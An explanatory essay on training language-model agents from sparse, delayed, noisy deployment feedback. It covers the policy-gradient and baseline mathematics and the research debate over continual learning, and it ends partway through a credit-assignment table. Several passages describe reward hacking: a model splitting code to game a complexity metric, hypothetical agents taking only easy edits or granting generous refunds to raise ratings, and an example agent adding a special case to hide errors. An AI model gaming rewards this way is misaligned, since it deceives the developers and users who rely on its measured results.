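# Learning from sparse and delayed real-world feedback after deployment

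## What feedback a deployed system gets, and how training uses rewards

Most machine-learning models finish learning before their developers release them. After release, during its *deployment*, a model does real work for users. The results of that work are its *outcomes*. For example, a company ships or discards code the model wrote, or a customer with a complaint leaves satisfied or switches to a competitor. Training on outcomes would target what users care about, but outcomes arrive late and in small numbers, many never arrive at all, and they depend on much besides the model. It is therefore unclear how much a model can learn from them while it is in use.

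A system built on a language model can change with experience in two ways. One is training on outcomes, which changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next word or action is. This change reaches everyone who uses the new version. The other is storing text. The system writes notes about a customer or a codebase to a file, and a program later puts them into the model's *context*, the text it reads before it acts. Notes take few resources, and a user can inspect and delete them, but they usually serve one person or team, and the model behaves as before without them. Both are learning in the ordinary sense, but from here on "learning" mainly means changing the weights.

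### Two running examples

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files or running commands. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Within minutes, the developer keeps or undoes the agent's edits, then sends a follow-up message, which may be a new request or an irritated correction. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own model on such reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this early feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit.

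The next signal is whether the change is merged. The agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted 9,428 closed pull requests from five coding agents in popular Python projects, of which 7,293 (77%) had been merged. The decision can be quick. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix performance problems and found that the median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for merged attempts and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, though a quarter of the rejections took more than a week.

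The last signal is whether code survives in the codebase. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 merged lines of code, some from agents and some from people, until someone changed them or 2025 ended. With every pull request weighted equally, 24% of the lines from assistants that work under a developer's supervision had changed by then, compared with 38% from the more autonomous agent Devin and 35% from people. The lines that changed did so after a median of about 40 days.

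The support agent at a food-delivery company is helping a customer whose dinner has not arrived. The customer replies within seconds or minutes and may give a rating when the conversation closes. Over the following days, they may write again about the same order, which suggests that the first conversation did not solve the problem. Over the following months, they may stop ordering. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Keeta, the international delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Most of its conversations never get a rating. The ratings depend on slow couriers, the refund policy and the food, none of which the agent controls. No program can verify that a whole conversation was handled correctly.

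In both examples the early events are *proxy signals*, which a trainer can observe soon and use in place of an outcome that takes longer. An accepted edit is a proxy for working software, and a good rating is a proxy for a customer who stays.

### Sparse, delayed, noisy, censored and missing

Feedback is *sparse* when it covers only a few tasks or only a few actions within a task. A coding agent may take a hundred steps and receive a single merge decision, often with no explanation. Only 39.7% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the data used for *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) received a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

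Feedback is *delayed* when it arrives long after the action, as with the 40 days above, and *noisy* when equally good work can get different verdicts. Pull request rejections are noisier than they look. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37% of the 480 rejected fixes closed within a day with no human text, and some closed only because Devin shuts its own requests after seven days of inactivity. Scoring these as failures in training would penalise code that nobody had judged.

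Survival is noisy too, partly because a line may change without having been wrong. When Rahman and colleagues sorted the commits that later modified agent code by purpose, 36% were bug fixes and 38% were improvements or new features. Results also depend on how survival is analysed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed such data under 88 combinations of defensible choices. When each line counted as independent evidence, Devin's lines changed sooner than human lines in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects. Only 3 of the 22 still showed this once the analysis accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. A reward based on survival would depend on which of these choices its designer made.

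An outcome is *censored* when it has not arrived by the time the trainer uses the data. It may still arrive, but until then it looks like a failure or a missing value. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives merge times for vLLM and SGLang, two large open-source projects for running language models. In the most recent period covered, half of the pull requests that merged did so within about a day, but the slowest tenth took more than 16.8 days in vLLM and more than 14.3 in SGLang. Labelling each pull request after two weeks would therefore have marked as unmerged at least a tenth of those that eventually merged.

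A *missing* outcome never arrives. There is some evidence that customers who leave no rating are less satisfied than those who do, so missing ratings may bias the data as well as shrink it. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company, of which customers rated 537, about 6%. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 out of 5. When a language model estimated satisfaction from the transcripts of all the conversations, the average was 2.91. The model's estimates correlated with customers' own ratings at only about 0.65, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a support agent that learned only from ratings would be learning from a minority of customers who were unusually satisfied.

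### From a reward to a change in the weights

The standard method for learning from such verdicts is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. The developer chooses how to set this number, called the *reward*, and it need not match the outcome. For example, a developer might give the support agent 1 for a rating of four or five stars and 0 for anything lower.

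The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as assigning a probability to each possible action, given the current situation and everything that came before. A *trajectory* is the full record of one task. For the support agent, Jiang and colleagues include the state of the order at the start, each message and database result the agent saw, each action it took, and how the task ended.

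What training needs from the reward is the *advantage* of each action: how much better things went than one would have expected at that point. A reward of 1 means little on a task where the model nearly always gets 1, and a good deal on a task where it nearly always fails. The *policy gradient* turns advantages into a change of weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives it in essentially this form:

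$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns with them. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The size of the advantage A sets how far to move, and a positive advantage makes the action more probable while a negative one makes it less probable. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and 𝔼 is an average over the trajectories that the policy itself produces.

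The expected result can come from a *value function*, a second learned model that estimates, from any point in a task, how well things will turn out. A simpler method is to let the model try the same task several times and use the average reward as the expected result. Suppose it tries eight times to repair one bug, and two attempts pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one an advantage of −0.25. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a popular variant, GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards within the group.

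In this simple version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent makes a bad guess but recovers and succeeds, training makes the guess more probable along with the recovery. Working out which actions contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*. Comparing many attempts helps, because the bad guess will also appear in attempts that fail.

### Training where a program can check the work

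A developer can easily run many attempts in a *sandbox*, a closed copy of a working environment where mistakes do no harm. If a program can also judge the results, the developer has a *verifiable reward*. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the typical case as a fixed checker, such as a suite of software tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a scheme in which the checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the autumn of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the method famous with its reasoning model R1.

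Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a coding agent. The trainer puts a codebase into an isolated container and gives the model a task. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the container's final state is the result. The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer scores the attempts and moves the weights towards the better ones. Cursor does not divide the scores by their spread within the group, because doing so would magnify trivial differences when every attempt is equally correct. The reward covers brevity, good engineering practice and how the agent communicates, as well as passing tests.

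A sandbox of this kind imitates the computer well but the user badly, because real requests are often vague. In a benchmark that Cursor drew from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, even though the median change was larger, at 181 lines compared with 7 to 10. Tests can determine whether code meets a specification, but they help less when the developer has not yet worked out what the code should do.

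### What changes when the work is real

| | Sandbox with an automatic check | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one task | Many | Usually one |
| After a mistake | The trainer restores the starting state | The mistake stands |
| Who bears the mistake | Nobody | A real user or customer |
| When the verdict comes | Within minutes, for every attempt | After minutes to months, for some attempts |
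| What the verdict covers | The checks that somebody wrote in advance | What happened, including causes outside the model |

With only one attempt per request, as in the first row, the group's average reward is that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero and the model doesn't update. The trainer must then estimate the expected reward with a value function or from similar requests. Going back to try a different reply doesn't help either because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, nobody can compute a customer's satisfaction with a reply the customer never received.

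A deployed system also cannot experiment freely. Gazi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has had its great successes where a system could practise almost without limit and the problem stayed the same afterwards, as when an agent trained wholly in a racing simulator beat champion human players. When a system works with people, its experiments can harm them, burden them or drive them away, and their needs change between one deployment and the next. This change is called *non-stationarity*. For example, when the delivery company revises its refund rules, a reply that was correct last month may now be wrong.

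Delay also causes a problem because the model changes before the outcome arrives. Data are *on-policy* when the model now in training produced them, and *off-policy* when an older or different model did. The policy gradient assumes on-policy data. Trainers can reuse older data by weighting each action by how much more or less likely the current model is to take it. Lambert warns that the updates can become destructively large when the two models differ greatly, so common methods cap the weights. Cursor releases versions trained on users' reactions as often as every five hours, partly to keep its data on-policy. At that pace, if a pull request took two weeks to merge, the model that wrote it would be about 67 versions old by then.

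Another problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into needlessly small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity. Proxy signals can be hacked in the same way. A coding agent rewarded for how many of its edits survive could attempt only easy edits, and a support agent trained on customer ratings could learn to give generous refunds to raise its ratings.

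To find out whether an update has helped, developers run an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version over the same period and compare the results. A holiday rush or a revised refund rule then affects both groups alike, whereas it could distort a before-and-after comparison. The test can compare only results that arrive before it ends. Two weeks would be enough to count the coding agent's accepted edits and most of its merges, but most of the later changes to the merged lines would not have happened yet.

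## The arguments for and against learning from deployment

An A/B test can show whether an update helped, but researchers disagree about whether deployed models should learn from outcomes at all. They have argued mostly in essays and interviews, with few experiments, so their arguments depend heavily on their assumptions.

### A world that keeps changing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to a practice they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it at release and retrain it once its performance drops. They argue that a system should never stop learning if it lacks the capacity, data or computing power to find the best possible policy but still receives a reward after release that its developers can trust. They call this situation *measurable deployment*.

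They start from a definition by Abel and colleagues (2023), who call a reinforcement learning problem "continual" if the best agents never stop learning. The best agent for checkers can stop, because researchers solved the game in 2007 and further learning would not win it any more games. A support agent has no such resting point. No policy within its reach is best in every situation it will meet, and the situations themselves keep changing. Behdin and colleagues give four sources of this non-stationarity:

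1. The system's own actions change its environment. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of content changes what its users like.
2. The environment also changes for outside reasons, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
3. The goal changes. When a company revises its priorities or safety rules, the same action earns a different reward.
4. New situations appear that training never covered, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible.

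The food-delivery agent could face all four in one winter. Its generous refunds encourage more complaints, snow slows the couriers, managers decide to cut refunds, and a payment company fails in a way nobody has seen before.

The mathematics behind the argument leaves out the sandbox's reset button. Behdin and colleagues describe an environment as a function

$$e: \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

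which takes the whole history of actions and observations so far (an element of 𝓗) and the next action (from 𝓐), and gives a probability for each possible next observation (in 𝓞). Since the history only grows, the agent can never go back to an earlier moment and try something else.

As a demonstration, they simulate a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A frozen policy fails as the friction builds up, while a policy that keeps learning maintains its performance. This shows that drift can ruin a frozen policy, but it is weak evidence about language models that learn from customers, because a simulator can compute the pendulum's reward exactly and nobody can measure a customer's satisfaction that way.

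The case for never-ending learning is also fairly narrow, because Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, and they want the agent to decide instead. Yet one of their main examples of success, Cursor's code-completion model Tab, improves through an engineering pipeline that ships a new version every hour and a half to two hours. The four sources are good reasons to update often, but they don't obviously justify taking the decision away from engineers.

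Behdin and colleagues make a larger assumption, that the reward is trustworthy. They list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback that companies already have. A click may be a poor guide to what the user needed, even though a company can count clicks reliably. The researchers accept that a system with no reward has nothing to learn from. They also suggest that when a reward comes too late, an agent might learn from changes in its own estimate of how well things are going. Their argument may therefore apply only weakly, or not at all, to a support agent whose customers mostly leave no rating.

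One objection is that developers can test a frozen model exhaustively before release. They reply that freezing a model does not guarantee safety, because it gets worse as the world changes from what it was trained on. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. This advice is sensible, but they do not compare the risk of freezing a model with the risk of updating it, and a bad update can introduce a new fault for every user at once.

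Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the more sweeping claim that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They call this the *big world hypothesis*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time. His new company, Oak Lab, is based on the hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the pair call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant, since people and animals have no separate phase of life for learning. He and Javed also think *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old skills when it trains on new data, can be cured.

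Few people would dispute that every simulator leaves something out, but the hypothesis cannot settle whether the missing part matters for a given job. Coding agents that learned largely in sandboxes already get most of their pull requests merged into codebases they did not practise on.

### What only deployment reveals

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, accepts that sandbox training works but argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a codebase. A developer can check an online purchase just as easily by looking for the item in the order history, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising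 the same checkout.

Developers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects AI to make this much cheaper, but they can't copy a court case, an election or a new business. The results of these may take years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

Patel's evidence for grindability is the slow progress of agents that operate ordinary computer programs. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Patel also offers other explanations: the models' training includes less good visual data, and an hour of video takes up about a million *tokens*, the word-sized units a model processes. The argument about court cases and businesses does not depend on this example and is harder to rebut.

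Patel also claims that the most valuable information appears only in deployment, where a model could learn how an organisation really works, what people want from it and which mistakes it tends to make. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and that almost none of that work improves the model.

Learning from deployment is difficult because a weight update needs so much data. According to Patel, every successful product that learns online has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. Tab, for instance, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which edits people accept. A single working session might teach a new employee a great deal, but it contains too little data to train a better model. This is a problem for Patel's own hopes, because if the most valuable lessons concern one particular company, they are also the lessons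 with the least data.

Patel sees two possible solutions. One is hindsight self-distillation, which trains a model to act from the start as it would have acted with the experience of a whole session. The other, which Patel calls "dreaming" and admits is speculative, would have the model build a simulation of the user's work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, is a precedent. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it rehearses many imagined games for each real step. An office is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game. Dreaming also relies on a simulator, which Sutton and Javed reject, and a model that could simulate a company faithfully would already have much of the knowledge it was supposed to gain from deployment.

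Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that training on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects such training to improve AI a great deal. Impressed by AI's advances in mathematics, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI research also consists largely of problems with measurable results.

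In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argues that missing learning abilities make current models less productive. For example, GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. However, Patel now expects AI that is good at AI research to produce more general systems, so rapid progress would not have to wait for models that learn well on the job.

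### Whether sandboxes and memory are enough

Patel also sets out the opposing view in order to question it. On this view, training is wasteful, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The user needs the model to learn quickly within its context. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context, and its weights would never have to change.

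*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Part of its argument is that training on a day's worth of data tends to either cause catastrophic forgetting or change the model very little. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes very long contexts as one approach to continual learning. Context lengths have been growing about thirtyfold a year, but long contexts are slow and expensive to run, and training on longer tasks slows research.

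In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn the way language models do, first by imitating a large number of demonstrations and then by practising in simulation. Vedder presents this as a victory for "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's essay on how general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, but Sutton draws nearly the opposite conclusion about simulators.

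Patel's main objection to relying on context is the amount of memory it takes up. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the context uses 320 kilobytes of working memory, so a million tokens of experience would fill about 320 gigabytes. The model's weights store about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, some 35 million times less. Newer designs compress the context, and a system can replace most of its history with short notes, so memory could still substitute for updating the weights, but it must be selective.

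Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by having one beginner try it, write down what went wrong and hand the instrument to the next beginner. The comparison applies less to knowledge that fits easily into a note, such as a refund rule, than to abilities that may not, such as sensing that a customer is about to give up. Even Behdin and colleagues allow that learning in context could count as continual learning, though they consider it an open question whether a limited context can support exploration and credit assignment.

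Agents that store lessons in memory also need good feedback. If a customer has only stopped replying and a support agent writes "the refund solved the problem", the agent has learned the wrong lesson, just as it would have if training had put that lesson into its weights. A note is easier to correct than weights, but someone still has to discover the mistake.

### Very sparse rewards, and who should own them

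Nathan Lambert, whose textbook supplied the policy gradient above, was mildly pessimistic in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) about training on tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive. He thought a separate goal, continually updating a model as people use it, would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody could predict.

Lambert presents the optimists' case fairly. In mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers worked better than scoring each step of a solution, which researchers had once expected to be necessary. The same might happen with much longer tasks. Training would then have to divide credit for one final reward sensibly among millions of tokens and handle attempts that finish long after the model has changed.

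Against this, Lambert points to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI trained it on browsing and tool-use tasks with the methods behind its earlier reasoning model o1. Lambert infers that training improved the separate skills, and that the model could handle long tasks because of prompting and longer run times. If so, OpenAI didn't need to work out how much each step contributed to a finished report. Reinforcement learning also usually needs many tries at similar problems, and the hardest real tasks allow the fewest. Lambert also worries that sparser rewards make it easier for a model to learn hidden shortcuts, because many intermediate steps can change without anyone noticing.

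Models can now work for much longer. Patel cites an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. This is evidence against a general doubt that models can do long tasks, but it does not settle Lambert's narrower point. A mathematical proof can be checked at the end, and the result is not enough to tell whether the model learned from rewards on tasks of that length or combined skills from shorter ones.

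Lambert has also questioned how much continual learning matters. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) argues that it is not a bottleneck on the current path of AI and that, when it comes, it will bring a new type of AI. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) similarly argues that models will become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier but will not make the models dramatically different in kind. Lambert and Patel now disagree more sharply than before, since Patel expects faster research to produce such a difference.

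Lambert's other objection, which would apply even if the technology worked perfectly, is to a company owning a fast feedback loop between a chatbot and its users. Social media feeds already learn continually from their users, and TikTok can work out a person's interests within minutes. A chatbot has far more intimate conversations and could be much better at influencing people. Lambert prefers memory features or models that learn on the user's own device.

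This objection is strongest when the reward is a user's attention or approval and the model adapts to one person. It is weaker when a coding agent learns from whether thousands of changes passed review. It also applies to memory to some extent, because a company can use stored conversations to tailor a chatbot to someone's weaknesses.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on questions that experiments could answer, such as how much a model can learn from an outcome. If 77% of an agent's pull requests get merged, as in the data above, learning only whether one was merged provides about 0.78 bits of information on average, less than the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A written correction can provide far more. Patel imagines a model in 2027 that works beside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model learns from the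 week's work, and the verdict is used only to decide whether to keep what it learned. This could make sparse feedback much more useful, provided the model drew the right lesson and the person judged the week correctly.

When rewards arrive late, an agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions led to them. Behdin and colleagues hope that it can use its own running estimates to do this, whereas Lambert doubts that it can be done reliably across very long tasks. To test this, researchers would have to keep the task and the reward fixed and vary only the delay.

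It is also unclear how well proxy signals resist reward hacking. Finding out requires continuing to measure the slower outcome, such as whether the code survives, as training raises the proxy score, rather than just measuring the proxy more often.

Pooling rare feedback from many customers can produce plenty of data if the customers want the same thing. But if one company wants generous refunds and another wants strict ones, a model trained on feedback from both, with nothing to indicate which company it is serving, will learn a compromise that suits neither. Identifying the company in the model's input solves this, but the model can then learn what is peculiar to each company only from that company's own sparse feedback.

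## Theory of sparse rewards: which action earned the outcome

A support agent would learn slowly from customer ratings even if every customer rated every conversation honestly and immediately. Each rating is a single number for dozens of actions, so it contains little information and doesn't show which action earned it. Delays and errors in the ratings make learning even slower.

### How much one verdict can teach

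A *bit* is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a task succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is 50%. When p is 2%, the average is only about 0.14 bits. A success would provide 5.6 bits but happens once in fifty attempts, and each failure provides 0.03 bits because it surprises nobody. Errors in the verdict reduce these figures further. If success is an even bet and one rating in five is wrong at random, a rating provides only 0.28 bits about what really happened.

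Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Even late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information. An agent on a long task may generate a million tokens before it receives at most one bit, so the same computing power yields roughly a million times less information. The essay describes these amounts as upper limits on what a model could learn, and much of what a model does learn from internet text is useless.

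An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits this account. The company trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on of 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion, so the update from reinforcement learning apparently takes up very little space.

Yet reinforcement learning works, sometimes after as few as ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits the reward provides all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental details of wording. A pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally needs only a small change in the right direction. This explanation seems right to me for sandboxes, but the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward.

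 A customer's rating, which also reflects the courier and the food, is a less well-aimed push.

### Noise that grows with the length of the task

The policy gradient multiplies one reward by a sum over every action in the trajectory. For a task with T steps, the estimate from a single trajectory is

$$\hat g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where R is the final reward and b is the reward the trainer expected. In a hard task, any one action has little to do with the final reward. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, show that the variance of the estimate is then roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the sum. The sum has T uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to T:

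$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx T\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Here σ² is the variance that a typical step contributes. Averaging over n trajectories divides the variance by n. If the useful signal stayed the same size, a 50-step task would need about 50 times as many trajectories as a one-step task for an equally precise estimate.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, estimates that the signal falls roughly a hundredfold relative to the noise in a task of 100 turns. This figure measures noise by its variance; the standard deviation, or typical size of the noise, grows tenfold. Tasks of such lengths are ordinary for coding agents. In one set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The noise can also make training fail. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows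 models that improve for hundreds of updates until the gradient suddenly surges and their scores collapse.

Salimans and colleagues avoid the growth with T, the length of the task, by making small random changes to the weights and comparing how whole versions of the model perform. In the worst case, however, the number of updates this method needs grows with the number of weights.

### How many ratings reveal an improvement

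Noise also limits what a company can detect in an A/B test. Suppose a new version of the support agent satisfies 51% of customers and the old one satisfies 50%. The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of rated conversations in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

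where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, n is about 39,200. If one customer in fifty leaves a rating, each version must handle about 1.96 million conversations. At the 6% rating rate of the consumer-goods company described earlier, each would need about 650,000.

The number of ratings needed falls with the square of the difference, so larger improvements are far easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes only about 1,560 ratings per group. Training doesn't require a detectable improvement at every update, since it adds up many small, noisy steps. But if offering a phone call raises satisfaction by one percentage point, the trainer needs tens of thousands of ratings with and without the offer to distinguish its effect from chance.

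### Baselines, and what happens to them in deployment

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is to choose b well. Subtracting this *baseline* does not bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The trainer can subtract any multiple of this sum without changing the average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action it helps score.

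Subtracting a baseline helps less when the agent succeeds less often. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on 98% of tasks, subtracting 0.98 cuts the average squared size of the reward term from 0.98 to about 0.02. If it succeeds on only 2% of tasks, subtracting 0.02 barely changes it.

A good baseline also reflects the difficulty of the particular request. GRPO estimates it from G attempts at the same prompt, and a close relative, the leave-one-out method, uses only the other attempts:

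$$b_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j \qquad\qquad b_{\text{leave-one-out}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

GRPO and the leave-one-out method both assume that the trainer can repeat the request under the same conditions. Deployment usually provides only one attempt, which makes GRPO's advantage zero and the leave-one-out formula divide by zero. A coding company could rerun the request on a copy of the codebase, but the developer would still judge only the version they received.

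Even in a sandbox, a group teaches nothing when all its attempts get the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such silent groups as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight attempts all get the same reward, leaving no difference to learn from, is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time and 85% when it succeeds 2% of the time. With one attempt it is 100%, whatever the success rate. Li and colleagues reduce the number of attempts needed by giving more weight to rewards from attempts whose tokens contribute most to the noise. Four attempts then do as well as 32, but a customer who asks once gives the model only one attempt.

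When each request is attempted only once, its reward can be compared with the average reward across different requests. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 128 mathematics problems attempted once each with training on 32 problems attempted four times each, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy differed by no more than half a percentage point. Failed attempts tended to run longer than successful ones, so when every token counted equally, the penalties for failure outweighed the rewards for success, and responses lengthened until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. Giving each attempt equal weight prevented this.

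The result shows that a model can learn from single attempts when a program checks the answers. A shared baseline leaves more noise in the learning signal when requests vary more in difficulty. Suppose half of customers have simple complaints, which the agent resolves 90% of the time, and half have hard ones, which it resolves 10% of the time. The variance of the reward is 0.09 around a separate baseline for each kind, but 0.25 around the overall average of 50%, so with the shared baseline much of the signal reflects which customers happened to write in.

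*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) instead keeps a running success rate for each prompt and updates it after each new result. The method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks. It assumes that prompts recur, but customers seldom send the same message about the same order. A company could keep a running rate for each type of complaint if complaints of the same type were about equally hard.

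### Value functions and temporal-difference learning

Except for the one from Li and colleagues, which changes from token to token, these baselines give every action in an attempt the same credit. A value function V, which developers also call a *critic*, can do better because it estimates the chance of success afresh at each step. *Temporal-difference learning* trains the critic by comparing one estimate with the next:

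$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is any reward that arrives at step t, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. When γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, δ is the change in the estimated chance of success. Training moves V(s_t) a little in the direction of δ, so the final outcome corrects the last estimate, which later corrects the one before it. Over many trajectories, the corrections reach the first step.

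The same differences can serve as credit for the actions. *Generalised advantage estimation* adds them up, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, an action's credit is the next change in the estimate. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the credit is the final reward minus V(s_t). Raising λ therefore makes credit depend less on the critic and more on the noisy outcome. Discounting also reduces noise, but it can leave early actions with almost no credit for a late reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 50 adds less than 1% of its value to the credit for the action at step 1.

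The method assumes that the critic is accurate for the current policy and that its input includes everything relevant to success. If both are true, δ equals an action's true advantage on average, although luck still affects δ in any one task.

### One failed task, scored two ways

Suppose a coding agent has to find out why an online shop shows some customers the wrong delivery date. After 50 steps it opens a pull request, which the maintainer rejects, so the reward is 0. The table compares an average baseline of 0.77 (the merge rate reported earlier) with temporal differences at λ = 0. The critic's estimates are invented for illustration.

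| Step | What the agent does | Estimated chance of a merge | Credit from the baseline | Credit from temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Traces the error to a time-zone conversion | 0.77 → 0.85 | −0.77 | +0.08 |
| 18 | Changes how the site displays dates, although the fault is in how it stores them | 0.85 → 0.35 | −0.77 | −0.50 |
| 30 | Adds a special case to hide the remaining errors | 0.35 → 0.30 | −0.77 | −0.05 |
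| 46 | Runs the existing tests, which pass | 0.30 → 0.40 | −0.77 | +0.10 |
| 50 | Opens the pull request, which the maintainer rejects | 0.40 → 0 | −0.77 | −0.40 |
| The other 45 | Reads files and makes routine edits | No change | −0.77 each | 0 |

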